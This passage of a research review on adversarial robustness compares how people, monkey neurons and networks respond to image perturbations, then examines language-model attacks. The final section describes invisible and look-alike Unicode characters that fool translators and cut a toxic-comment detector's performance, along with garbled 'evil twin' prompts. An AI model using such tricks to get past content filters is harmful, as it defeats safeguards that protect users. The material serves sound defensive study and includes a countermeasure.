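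The remaining agreement depended on the answer options. Dujmović and colleagues took ten of the images and offered four labels for each. One image contains a glowing orange curve, which the network labels "volcano". If the other three labels are random, "volcano" may be the only one that suggests anything orange and glowing. One group of 100 people saw random alternatives and chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. Another 100 saw alternatives with similar visible features, such as "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", and chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The network had 1,000 labels to choose from and assigned over 99% confidence to its choice. People could use the colour or shape to rule out some labels, but usually not to identify one.

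Agreement also depended on which images were used. The same algorithm had evolved several images for each label, and Dujmović and colleagues compared the most and least convincing. Agreement was well above chance for the most convincing images and below chance for the least convincing. They also found that agreement was at chance overall for some kinds of fooling image.

Fooling images test excess invariance, so these results are weak evidence about small changes to recognisable pictures. Zhou and Firestone also tested 100 handwritten digits that an attack had altered, changing up to 14% of the pixels. Participants had to choose which digit, other than the original, the network had reported. According to Dujmović and colleagues, they chose the network's answer for 16% of the images, compared with the 11% expected from guessing. Because the original digit was not an option, the experiment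 cannot show whether anyone would have misread the altered one.

Agreement was higher, at 73% with two options, for photographs in which the perturbation filled a small patch near one corner. But those patches sometimes look like miniature pictures of the target class, as the designers of the attack had noted, so participants may simply have recognised the picture.

### Choosing between two perturbed copies

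Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and used much smaller perturbations, from 2/255 to 16/255. Each participant saw two perturbed copies of one photograph side by side and chose the copy that looked more like a given class. For example, participants might see two copies of a photograph of an omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and choose which looked more like a cat.

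Asking which of two copies of a picture looks more like a cat can reveal an influence too weak to change what anyone calls the picture. Suppose a person calls something a cat when its resemblance to one reaches 100 points, and an omelette scores 5. A perturbation that adds 1 point raises the score only to 6, so the person still doesn't call it a cat. But if the person compares two copies side by side, and only one has the extra point, that point is the whole difference between their scores. If the person's impression of each copy also fluctuates at random by about 14 points, they will pick the copy with the extra point about 52% of the time.

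Distinguishing 52% from 50% takes many choices. Each of the three main experiments had about 390 participants, who each made 96 choices, not counting attention checks. That gives roughly 9,300 choices for each of the four budgets, with an expected random error of about half a percentage point, so a bias of two points stands out clearly.

At a perturbation budget of 2/255, people in the omelette type of experiment chose the copy favoured by the perturbation 52% of the time, while a network not used to design the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. If the perturbation determined some choices and the rest were random, it would have determined 4% of the people's choices and 71% of the network's. The human bias grew with the budget, but averaged only 5 to 7 percentage points above chance across all four budgets.

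The three experiments used different controls, which ruled out other explanations to different degrees. In one, both copies showed an object of the class in question, with one perturbed to look more like that class to a network and the other less, so people might have chosen the sharper copy. In another, one copy had the perturbation flipped from left to right, which made the two perturbations equally strong. People found the unflipped copies more distorted, but a further test indicated that they were not choosing on that basis. The omelette design avoids both problems, because people chose differently between the same two copies depending on whether they were asked about cats or trucks. A general preference for sharp or distorted pictures could not produce that difference.

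Participants made relatively few errors when they classified single images in the ordinary way, even with perturbations of 16/255.

People may show this small bias because they are slightly sensitive to some of the patterns networks use. Veerabadran and colleagues designed their perturbations against six networks together and made them withstand rotation, shifting and changes of scale. This favours patterns that many networks respond to, which Ilyas and colleagues would expect to be useful for recognising real objects. It probably excludes flaws peculiar to one network, like those in Nakkiran's non-transferring examples, so the experiments don't show whether people respond to such flaws.

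In a further experiment at 16/255, 396 participants chose images perturbed using vision transformers more often than those perturbed using convolutional networks as examples of the target class. The transformers' perturbations followed edges more closely, and people tended to choose the copy whose perturbation contained stronger edges.

### Perturbations designed with robust networks

Altered images sway people far more when the network used to design them has had adversarial training. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) ran projected gradient descent on an ordinary ResNet-50 and on adversarially trained versions of it. They showed the resulting images to 119 people online for 200 milliseconds each and asked them to choose one of nine categories, such as dog, bird or crab.

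With an L2 budget of 30, perturbations from the ordinary network had almost no effect on people. Those from a network adversarially trained with a budget of 3 changed about 90% of the answers. The researchers could also steer people towards a category the researchers had chosen, which participants picked 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Blending in a photograph of the intended category, within the same budget, had no such effect.

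The results were much the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so this effect, unlike the one Elsayed and colleagues found, did not depend on a very short glimpse. However, no participant had unlimited viewing time.

These budgets need converting before they can be compared with the standard 8/255. Changing all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 image by 8/255 gives an L2 length of 8/255 × √150,528, or about 12.2. The budget of 30 is about two and a half times as large, equal to a change of about 20/255 in every value. The table converts the other budgets the same way, as if every image were this size.

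| Experiment | Networks used to design the changes | Budget | Largest L2 length | Viewing time | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veerabadran and colleagues, smallest budget | Six networks together | 2/255 | 3.0 | Unlimited | 52% of choices follow the perturbation (chance 50%) |
| Gaziv and colleagues | One ordinary network | L2 of 30 | 30 | 200 ms | Almost none |
| Gaziv and colleagues | One adversarially trained network | L2 of 30 | 30 | 200 ms | About 90% of answers change |
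| Elsayed and colleagues | Ten ordinary networks together | 32/255 | 48.7 | 63 or 71 ms | 4 to 9 points more errors than with flipped perturbations |

The 90% result does not mean that people are as fragile as ordinary networks, which can lose all their accuracy at 8/255. Gaziv and colleagues tested the images on a second robust network with the same design and training but a different random start. People needed perturbations about twice as large as that network did to change their answers as often.

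Smaller budgets may also have had some effect. Gaziv and colleagues report that their best method first moved more than 10% of choices to the intended category at a budget of 9, which would be below 12.2. But they say they searched budgets only up to 30, yet they list 47 and 196 for two weaker methods, so these numbers may not be on the L2 scale.

An L2 budget of 30 also lets an attacker make a large change to one part of an image. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, so a budget of 30 is enough to replace a square of about 52 by 52 pixels, or 5% of the picture, with part of another photograph. A small but recognisable dog might fit in that space. Guo and colleagues cite Tramèr and colleagues for the same point, that an attacker with a budget above 20 can change people's answers by pasting in an object. The blended photographs in the 2023 experiment spread the change over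 the whole image, so they do not show what effect a pasted object would have had by comparison.

It is also unclear whether the participants made a mistake. If most people see a dog in an altered photograph of a bird, there is no longer a stable human answer against which to judge a network. A network that still answered "bird" would show excess invariance. Elsayed and colleagues treated an unhurried person's answer as correct and a hurried person's different answer as the error. The 2023 experiment had no such reference, so its result shows that human categories can lie closer together than researchers had assumed, but not necessarily that people misperceive the images.

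Adversarial training probably has this effect because it makes a network stop depending on faint patterns. To change a robust network's answer, the search has to alter something larger that people also use, such as an outline or a patch of fur. The same training makes a network's metamers easier for people to recognise. But it does not guarantee that the network will sort images the way people do, as the title of *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) states.

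People also differ in how they judge images. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes images made near networks' decision boundaries to bring out these differences. Response times were related to how uncertain the answers were, and the researchers then chose images intended to steer particular individuals. An average over many participants can therefore hide an image's strong effect on a few of them.

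### Recordings from the visual cortex

Changes that hardly affect what people report can still strongly affect the activity at single recording sites in the brain. Guo and colleagues recorded from 21 sites in a macaque's inferior temporal cortex, the last main stage of the pathway that monkeys and people use to recognise objects. Each site picks up the activity of several nearby neurons.

The researchers had no gradient for the recorded sites, so they fitted an adversarially trained network to the recordings and used its gradients instead. They used gradient descent on this model to find the perturbations that should raise or lower a site's activity the most, showed the monkey each perturbed image for 100 milliseconds, and refitted the model to the new recordings. They repeated these steps over six days.

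To compare the sites with units in a network, they divided each change in response by that site's or unit's normal variation across photographs. For units near the end of an ordinary ResNet-50, the change was more than ten times the normal variation. The monkey's sites were about ten times less sensitive than those units, but slightly more sensitive than the units of two adversarially trained networks.

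Perturbations with an average L2 length of 4 could also make a site respond as strongly to images from its least preferred category as to natural images from its most preferred one. At a length of 10, the average response to the perturbed images was 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for natural images from the preferred category. Both lengths are below 12.2, the length that corresponds to 8/255. The perturbed images did not usually look like the preferred category.

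In a later study, *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) controlled several neural sites at once in six experiments on three macaques. They recorded responses to natural images on the first day, fitted a model to them overnight, and on the second day showed perturbed images designed to push activity at typically ten sites in a chosen direction. In one example, a site that normally produced 54 to 294 spikes per second averaged 514 when the researchers targeted it, while its neighbours changed little. Across four experiments with more general targets, the intended shift was about two and a half times as large as the unintended one.

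Guo and colleagues describe the perturbations in their examples as nearly imperceptible, but their experiments measured neural activity, not what the monkeys thought they saw. A large change in activity at a few sites need not change the animal's judgement, because other neurons may outweigh it or later stages of processing may correct it. They suggest correction at later stages as one possible explanation for their results. The other is that primate vision is less robust than it seems, and nobody has yet found the images that would show this.

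Brain scans have not shown whether the same changes affect people. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) used scans of people viewing natural scenes to build models of brain regions that respond to faces, bodies and places. Tiny targeted perturbations moved the models built on robust networks, but not those built on standard networks, in directions that resemble the brain's own. The perturbations were tested on the models, and their effect on the real brain regions is unknown, according to the paper.

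### Searching without a gradient

Nobody can compute a gradient for a human brain, so every experiment described here used perturbations designed for something other than the brain. People's apparent robustness is therefore hard to interpret. A new network tested only on Nakkiran's non-transferring examples would have seemed almost immune, but under a direct attack it would presumably have failed as badly as the network those examples were designed to fool.

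Estimating the gradient from people's answers would take impractically long. The simplest method changes one value at a time and records any shift in judgement. For an image with 150,528 values, this would take about 84 hours at two seconds per trial, with one trial per value. Each trial would have to be repeated, because changing one value would have a tiny effect. Veerabadran and colleagues needed thousands of choices to measure a two-point bias from changing all the values together. More efficient searches exist, but they would still depend on slow and inconsistent answers.

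In the monkey experiments, the effect of the smallest perturbations grew 2.7 times between the second and sixth days, as Guo and colleagues' model improved. A better search could find perturbations with larger effects, so their figures are minimum estimates of the sites' sensitivity. The human results are minimum estimates for the same reason.

Human vision also has some excess sensitivity, at least in brief glimpses and close comparisons, but perturbations that fool ordinary networks barely affect it. Elsayed and colleagues suggested two possible reasons why people resist these perturbations when they have time to look. Feedback within the brain might make people robust, in which case copying it could help protect networks. Or people might have weaknesses of their own that attacks designed on networks without feedback don't exploit. Only a search aimed directly at human vision could distinguish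 these explanations.

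## Comparisons across models: whether robustness and human-like vision go together

Networks and people differ in more than how they respond to small perturbations. They also make different mistakes on ordinary pictures and rely to different degrees on texture and shape. If these differences had a common cause, more robust networks should have more human-like vision, and vice versa. Researchers have tested both predictions by comparing many networks.

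### What adversarial training has achieved

The main public record of robust networks is RobustBench, a leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues described in *RobustBench* (2020). It tests every network with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that includes improved versions of PGD and one attack that needs no gradients. A defence therefore can't score well just by making its gradients useless. In late 2020, the leaderboard's web page, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, ranked 46 networks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Four of the published defences had a robust accuracy below 2%.

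In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reported the highest robust accuracy on this test at the time, 73.71%.

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| RobustBench leader, late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
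| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Robust accuracy rose by about 22 points in the first three years and by only 8 in the next four. Clean accuracy rose too, so making a network robust now lowers it by less than in 2017. Robust networks are still less accurate on clean images than the best networks without adversarial training, which classify almost every CIFAR-10 test image correctly.

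Extra training images account for much of the progress. The 2020 leaderboard includes two networks of the same design, one trained with additional images and one without. The network trained with additional images had a robust accuracy of 65.87%, compared with 57.14% for the other, and a clean accuracy of 91.10%, compared with 85.29%. This fits Schmidt and colleagues' argument that robust classifiers need more examples, although the two training runs may have differed in other ways.

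For ImageNet, the leaderboard uses a budget of 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 budget. Swin-L, a transformer that ranked high in early 2025, has 79.7% clean accuracy and 62.3% robust accuracy. Both figures come from a random sample of 1,000 images, so each could be off by two or three points.

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation. With ten steps of PGD per image, each training step takes about nine times as much as an ordinary one. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network also learned from 300 million different computer-generated images, 6,000 times as many as the CIFAR-10 training set contains. Its training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. By the same method of estimation, the 7-billion-parameter Llama language model took about 4 × 10²², so the network used a few per cent as much computation as a general language model to learn to sort tiny pictures into ten classes. *Scaling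 Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) notes that the most robust networks are often very large and come from industrial laboratories with big computing budgets.

### How far more computation would help

Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images, then fitted formulas to the results. If the generated images were as good as real ones, the loss in their main formula would be

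$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E ,$$

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the training set grows. E remains however much computation is available. With images from one of the better generators, the fitted floor was 0.56, and the formula predicts 0.48 for perfect images. Bartoldson and colleagues converted the lower floor into a robust accuracy of about 90%.

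Getting close to that limit would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024. That is up to a billion times as much computation as their best network used, so the forecast extends far beyond what they could test. A second formula that also fitted the results well gave a floor of 0.52 instead of 0.48. Both formulas describe one family of networks trained in one way, and their constants would be different for a better training method.

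More efficient training already helps a little. According to the formulas, earlier researchers had trained networks that were too large on too few images. A network less than a third the size of the previous record holder reached 71.59%, about one percentage point higher, using the same amount of computation.

Bartoldson and colleagues found that the number of parameters and the number of training images should grow at about the same rate when the generated images are good. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that ten times as much data reduced the success rate of attacks by about 3.2% on average, while a model ten times as large reduced it by about 13.4%. Some networks trained on carefully selected images, such as DINOv2, were more robust than others trained on much larger but less carefully selected collections.

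### When the perturbation changes the right answer

A limit of 90% might mean that some test images no longer have a correct label after an attack alters them. To check this, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of the research team classified the altered images and then the originals, and rated their confidence as high or low. GPT-4 also classified the altered images.

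On average, the three people classified about 64% of the altered images correctly. Assuming they would also have correctly classified every image the network got right, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit for networks.

The researchers counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the test set. In 39% of these, most of the raters made the same mistake as the network. One altered photograph of a horse no longer looked like a horse to people. The standard budget of 8/255 can therefore change what people see, at least in images of 32 by 32 pixels. A network that still gave these images their original label would show excess invariance.

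Invalid images explain only part of the gap between networks and people. Without them, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, while the estimate for people rises to 96.46%. The network still fails on 1,902 images that the researchers judged valid.

The match between the human estimate and the predicted limit may also be partly a coincidence. By the reported figures, people misclassified more than a tenth of the unperturbed originals of these 2,629 images, so the perturbations did not cause all of their errors. The attack also targeted only one network, and Gaziv and colleagues' results suggest that an attack on an even more robust one might produce more invalid images and a lower human score.

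### Whether more human-like networks are more robust

Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, compared 144 networks on 105 tests from Brain-Score, which measures how closely networks resemble biological vision. The neural tests compare a network's activations with recordings from the visual cortex. The behavioural tests compare its answers with people's. The engineering tests measure its accuracy on ordinary and distorted pictures, so they concern human likeness only indirectly.

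The researchers averaged each network's scores within each kind of test and compared these averages with its robust accuracy on ImageNet. The table shows how much of the variation in robust accuracy each average explains.

| Average score | Budget 0.25/255 | Budget 0.5/255 | Budget 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural tests | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Behavioural tests | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Engineering tests | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

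Even the neural tests' 9.4% corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.31. Performance on the engineering tests was the best predictor, though these tests have the least to do with resemblance to people.

The fall from left to right is hard to interpret. Most of these networks had no adversarial training, and such networks lose nearly all their accuracy at small budgets. If most scores are close to zero at 1/255, there is little variation left to explain. Hoak and colleagues chose unusually small budgets for this reason, so we can learn little from their results about the budgets used on RobustBench.

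Some individual tests predicted robustness better than the averages. At the largest budget, the best neural predictor was how closely a network matched the recorded responses of V2, an early area of the visual cortex, to natural textures. Among the engineering tests, the best predictors used pictures in which shape and texture conflict. Networks that classified these pictures by shape, as people do, tended to be more robust. Scores on tests based on brain scans, however, often correlated negatively with robustness.

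Hoak and colleagues call the best tests strong predictors, but the scale of their chart suggests that the correlations hardly exceed 0.4 in size. A correlation of 0.4 would explain about 16% of the variation. Picking the best of 105 tests also favours those that correlate strongly by chance. If the 144 networks were unrelated, the strongest of 105 random correlations would typically be a little above 0.2. But many are variants of the same few designs, and if they amounted to only 50 unrelated networks, chance alone could produce a correlation of about 0.4.

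The results for different types of test also changed between two versions of the study. The earlier version, with 118 networks, found that neural tests had the steadiest positive correlations with robustness as the budget grew, while results for engineering tests were mixed. The later version found the reverse. The researchers had added networks and switched to a rank correlation, and either change could explain the difference. In both versions, average scores predict robustness poorly, and some tests involving texture and shape predict it better.

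Hoak and colleagues had to exclude seven networks whose first stage imitates the primary visual cortex, because the design's altered gradients prevented AutoAttack from running properly. Earlier research had reported that this design made networks more robust, but Hoak and colleagues suspect that the earlier tests overestimated its robustness. The exclusion removed some of the networks most deliberately modelled on biology.

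### Whether more robust networks are more human-like

The opposite prediction has more support. Tsipras and colleagues found that the gradients of robust networks tend to follow edges and other features that people recognise, while those of ordinary networks look like noise. Adversarial training also makes a network's metamers easier for people to recognise, and perturbations designed with robust networks sway people's judgement more than those designed with ordinary ones. In these experiments, however, researchers search for images that have a particular effect on a network, so the results don't show whether the network judges ordinary pictures as a person or a monkey would.

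Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, compared networks with two macaques on unperturbed pictures. They used recordings from 100 neurons per animal in V4 and the inferior temporal cortex, two late stages of the visual pathway. The monkeys viewed 3,200 pictures of objects in eight classes, such as boats, chairs and faces.

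For each pair of classes, the researchers looked for the direction in the monkey's neural activity that best separates them. A picture's position along that direction shows how strongly the activity favours one class over the other. For example, one boat might fall far from the planes, while another falls near the middle. The researchers did the same for each network, using its last internal layer, then correlated the two sets of positions within each class to test whether the same boats were clear or ambiguous in both. Correlating within a class prevents a network from scoring well just because it and the monkey can both tell boats from planes.

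Noise in the recordings lowers such correlations. To correct for it, Qian and colleagues divided each observer's neurons or units into two halves and calculated

$$\rho_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r_{\text{cross}}}{r_{\text{self}}},$$

where r_cross is the average correlation between halves from different observers and r_self is the average correlation between halves from the same observer. If two halves of one brain correlate at only 0.5, and halves of different brains correlate at 0.25, the corrected value is 0.5.

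The two monkeys had a correlation of 0.57 with each other. The 43 networks with ordinary training had an average correlation of 0.29 with the monkeys, and the nine adversarially trained networks averaged 0.27. The adversarially trained networks correlated much more strongly with one another, at 0.69. Adversarial training therefore seems to lead networks of different designs to a similar solution, but one that is no closer to the monkeys'.

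Lower accuracy doesn't explain this result. Among the 43 ordinary networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to be less similar to the monkeys (correlation −0.70). Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, so if the robust networks had followed this pattern, they should have resembled the monkeys more than average.

The monkey comparison used only two animals, so the figure of 0.57 comes from a single pair, and another pair might agree much more or less. Qian and colleagues also warn against assuming that the results hold for people, since the objects may mean different things to monkeys.

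The choice of measure also matters. Earlier studies used Cohen's kappa, which measures how often two observers agree beyond what chance would produce, and found that networks agreed with each other far more than with people. Qian and colleagues showed that kappa also depends on how accurate the observers are. If two observers differ by 30 percentage points in accuracy, their kappa cannot exceed 0.45, however similar their judgements are otherwise. Shared biases can also raise kappa, as when two networks overuse the same label.

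### Pictures on which robust networks disagree

Tests with ordinary pictures may miss differences among people and networks, because most classify the pictures correctly. In 2020, Golan and colleagues introduced a harder test using controversial stimuli, which are images designed to make two networks give different answers. With small images, people usually agreed with the robust network when it was paired with an ordinary one. When both networks were robust, people often could not recognise the images.

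In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues made controversial stimuli that people could classify more consistently. They used BigGAN, a program that generates images from a list of numbers, instead of changing pixels directly. For two networks f and g and two classes A and B, they searched for the image x with the lowest value of

$$-\log f(A\mid x)-\log g(B\mid x).$$

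The value is low only if f classifies the image as A with high confidence and g classifies it as B with high confidence. For example, one network might classify the image as a lion and the other as a golden retriever. The search used no gradients. It tried many lists of numbers and repeatedly adjusted its choices towards the most successful ones.

Reznik and colleagues applied this to four robust ImageNet networks, which form six pairs. With eight classes and three images for every combination, they produced 1,008 images. Sixty people each judged 168 of the images, choosing between the two networks' answers with no time limit. Every image received ten judgements.

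The four networks matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the images designed to target the networks. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

Most of this contrast follows from the design. The two networks always give different answers, and a participant must choose one of them, so every choice matches exactly one network. The two scores must therefore average 50%, however participants choose. The four reported scores also average 50.0%. The average would be the same even if all four networks agreed with people on 99% of all images that BigGAN could make, because the search could still pick out the rare images on which two of them differ.

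The individual scores could still have differed. In a simulation where people judged images as one of the networks did, that network scored 85.5% to 87.9%, so the other three would have had to average about 38%. The real scores therefore show that none of the four networks was much closer to people than the others, but not how close any of them was. The same limit applies to the images on which all ten participants agreed, where the networks scored 45.3% to 54.5%.

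A comparison with 17 other robust networks from RobustBench is more informative, because these networks were not used to make the images and nothing forced their scores towards 50%. On average, their choices matched an individual participant's 67.3% of the time, while participants' choices matched one another's 81.3% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the networks reached about 55% of the above-chance agreement found between people. The best network matched people's choices only 73.2% of the time.

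These images probably make the 17 networks look less human-like than they would on an unbiased sample. The search picked images that at least one robust network gets wrong by human standards, and similarly trained networks may share that weakness. Nobody searched for images on which people disagree. Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that people might have individual weaknesses, which would be hard to find because it is difficult to target one person's vision.

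The comparison also covers only robust networks, so it cannot show whether adversarial training brought them closer to people. Ordinary networks might have done worse on the same images. The results do show that a network can have high robust accuracy and still respond very differently from people. Adversarial training only controls a network's answers on images close to its training photographs, and most of these generated images are well outside that range.

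Reznik and colleagues suggest training networks to model what images of each class look like, rather than only to tell the classes apart. Nguyen and colleagues had blamed fooling images on networks' failure to learn what each class looks like. Golan and colleagues found that classifiers of this kind predicted human judgements of small images better than the other networks they tested, but nobody has shown that the same holds for controversial stimuli at the scale of ImageNet.

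### Why correlations across networks are hard to interpret

Among the 17 networks, those with higher robust accuracy did not agree noticeably more with people. But all 17 came from near the top of the leaderboard, so they differed less in robustness than networks in general. With only 17 networks, a correlation must also reach about 0.48 to be significant at the 5% level, so a moderate relationship could easily go undetected.

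Adversarial training changes many properties of a network at once, so any two of them will tend to correlate across a mixture of ordinary and robust networks, even if neither affects the other. Most of the correlation that Feather and colleagues found between robustness and recognisable metamers came from such a mixture. Mixing may also contribute to the link that Salvatore and colleagues found between robustness and the dimension of perceptual manifolds.

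If networks that rely on shape tend to be more robust, researchers could use a quick test of shape preference to choose which networks to examine further. But this correlation would not show that teaching a network to rely on shape would make it robust.

To find out whether robustness and human-like vision affect each other, researchers would have to change one and measure the other. According to Qian and colleagues, Dapello and colleagues did this in 2022 by training networks to match recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys. The networks became more robust to adversarial perturbations and behaved more like people. If networks trained to match scrambled recordings improve less, this is stronger evidence that human-like vision can increase robustness than a correlation would be.

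## Evidence from text, sound and games

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from image networks, but language models, speech recognisers and even a Go program have similar weaknesses. The reasons are not always the same, but these cases suggest that the gap is not caused only by something particular to pictures, such as the thousands of pixel values that an attacker can adjust by tiny amounts.

### What a language model receives

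A reader sees text as shapes on a screen, but a computer stores it as code numbers, one for each character. A program called a tokeniser groups the characters into tokens, often words or parts of words, and each token has a number in a fixed list. The language model receives only these token numbers and looks up a set of learned values for each one.

Raising a pixel's value from 120 to 121 makes it slightly brighter, but raising a token's number by one usually replaces it with an unrelated token. An attacker therefore can't spread a faint change over a whole text, so attacks are usually limited by the number of edits rather than by an L∞ or L2 distance.

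Similarity is also less clear for text than for pictures, because two texts can look the same, or look different but mean the same thing.

### Text that looks the same but has a different encoding

The Latin letter "a" looks identical to a Cyrillic letter in most fonts, but the two have different code numbers. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) replaced one letter of a company's name with its Cyrillic lookalike, and Google Translate translated the name as the Russian word for "father".

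They also inserted characters that take up no space on the screen, stored characters in a different order from the one displayed, and added characters followed by codes that delete them from the display. An automated search tried many combinations of edits and kept the most damaging, using only the model's outputs.

Boucher and colleagues tested eight models with up to five edits per text. In one test, a model had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Five edits produced the answer the attacker wanted in up to 80% of attempts. Without edits the figure would be about a third, because one of the three possible targets is the correct answer. Edits also reduced the performance of an IBM toxic-comment detector by up to 75%. Invisible characters had no effect on the detector, probably because its tokeniser ignores them.

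Unlike a perturbed photograph, a text with invisible characters looks exactly the same on screen as the original, so no reader could find the edit by looking harder. The model's input includes these characters, which the reader can't see.

This mismatch is easier to remove in text than in images. Boucher and colleagues drew each text as an image and used character-recognition software to read it back before translation. This stopped every attack that used invisible, reordered or deleted characters, and most attacks that used look-alike letters. It also lowered the translation score on unaltered text by 6.2%, because the software sometimes misread it. This defense wouldn't work for image networks, because the perturbation is part of the picture.

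Systems that don't clean their input remain vulnerable to invisible and look-alike characters. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) reports that these characters survive text messaging and display normally on Android phones and iPhones. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that chatbots now recognise many look-alike characters, but that most of the popular ones failed on a version of the digit 7 that people read easily. The researchers were looking for characters that would defeat the chatbots, so this example does not show how common such failures are.

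### Unreadable prompts that work like readable ones

Language models have a counterpart to fooling images, a garbled prompt that affects a model much as an ordinary one does. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues call it an "evil twin" in *Prompts have evil twins* (2023). According to *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024), researchers had been using automated searches to find unintelligible prompts since 2019, but mostly to obtain one particular output.

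Melamed and colleagues started with an ordinary prompt, such as a request to describe how stars form, and collected 100 responses to it from a language model called Vicuna. They then searched for a different string of tokens that made those responses as probable as possible. At each step, gradients suggested which tokens to replace. The distance between the original prompt p\* and a new prompt p is

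$$d(p^{*},p)=\mathbb{E}_{r\sim P(\cdot\mid p^{*})}\big[\log P(r\mid p^{*})-\log P(r\mid p)\big],$$

where r is a response to the original prompt. The distance is zero if both prompts give every response the same probability.

For the prompt about stars, the garbled version had a distance of 4.4. With natural logarithms, this means that a typical response is about 80 times as probable after the original prompt as after the garbled one, a difference of only about 4% per token over a response of 100 tokens. For comparison, the researchers showed GPT-4 the 100 responses and asked it to guess the prompt. It guessed a sensible question about how stars form, but the distance was 16.3, which corresponds to a factor of about 12 million.

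The researchers repeated this with 100 prompts. When the search started from GPT-4's guess, it found a closer match than that guess for 92% of the prompts. When it started from arbitrary tokens, it found a closer match than GPT-4's guess for 54%, so its results were about as close to the original prompts as GPT-4's readable guesses.

Garbled prompts made for Vicuna also worked on other models. GPT-4 rated whether each response faithfully answered the original prompt. It gave the top rating for 75 of the 100 prompts with Gemini Pro, 62 with GPT-4 itself and 36 with Claude 3 Haiku. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

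The published examples of garbled prompts, however, often keep a word or two of the original, so a person or another model could guess the topic. Testing prompts made of only the surviving words would show how much the rest contributes. It probably contributes something, because replacing random tokens did more damage to the garbled prompts than to ordinary ones.

### Rewordings that change the answer

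People usually give the same answer when a question is rephrased. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 language models do the same. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and two automatic checks removed any that seemed to change the meaning. People who reviewed about 1,250 pairs of questions agreed with the checks 92% to 98% of the time. The paraphrases were ordinary rewordings, not ones chosen to mislead the models.

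Rewording the questions usually changed average accuracy by less than five percentage points, but it changed the results on individual questions much more. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 was right 38.3% of the time with the original wording and 38.4% when scored by its most common result across all wordings. The two results differed on 13.9% of the questions, but the gains and losses almost cancelled out.

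Some of these changes are less serious than they sound, because switching between a wrong answer and no answer counts as a change. The smaller model, Qwen 3 1.7B, answered only about 1% of SimpleQA questions correctly, but its result changed on 21.8% of the questions, so nearly all of those changes must have been of this kind.

The figures for school mathematics problems are easier to compare with robust accuracy. GPT-4.1 solved 94.0% of these problems in their original wording, but its result varied with the wording on 15.05% of the problems, so it failed on at least one wording of each. Choosing the worst wording of every problem would therefore reduce its accuracy to 85% or less.

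Faulty paraphrases may account for part of that drop. If 2% to 8% of paraphrases changed the question, and each problem had five paraphrases, between 10% and 34% of problems would have at least one faulty paraphrase. Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checks did not change their conclusions.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both more capable models, alongside smaller ones. They altered multiple-choice questions from six collections without changing the correct answers. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost under the most damaging change of each type, averaged over the six collections.

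| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Symbols or spaces around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Typos and odd spacing reduced the performance of both stronger models more than paraphrases did. Tokenisation may be part of the reason, since a typo can split a familiar word into tokens that rarely occur together, while a paraphrase consists of ordinary words. The paraphrases may also have been unusually easy. Romanou and colleagues point out that GPT-4o wrote them and may have made the language more uniform.

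Reasoning before answering helped only a little. Under the most damaging word-level changes, it reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss from 2.79 to 2.38 points. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might do better at its normal settings. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may be less sensitive.

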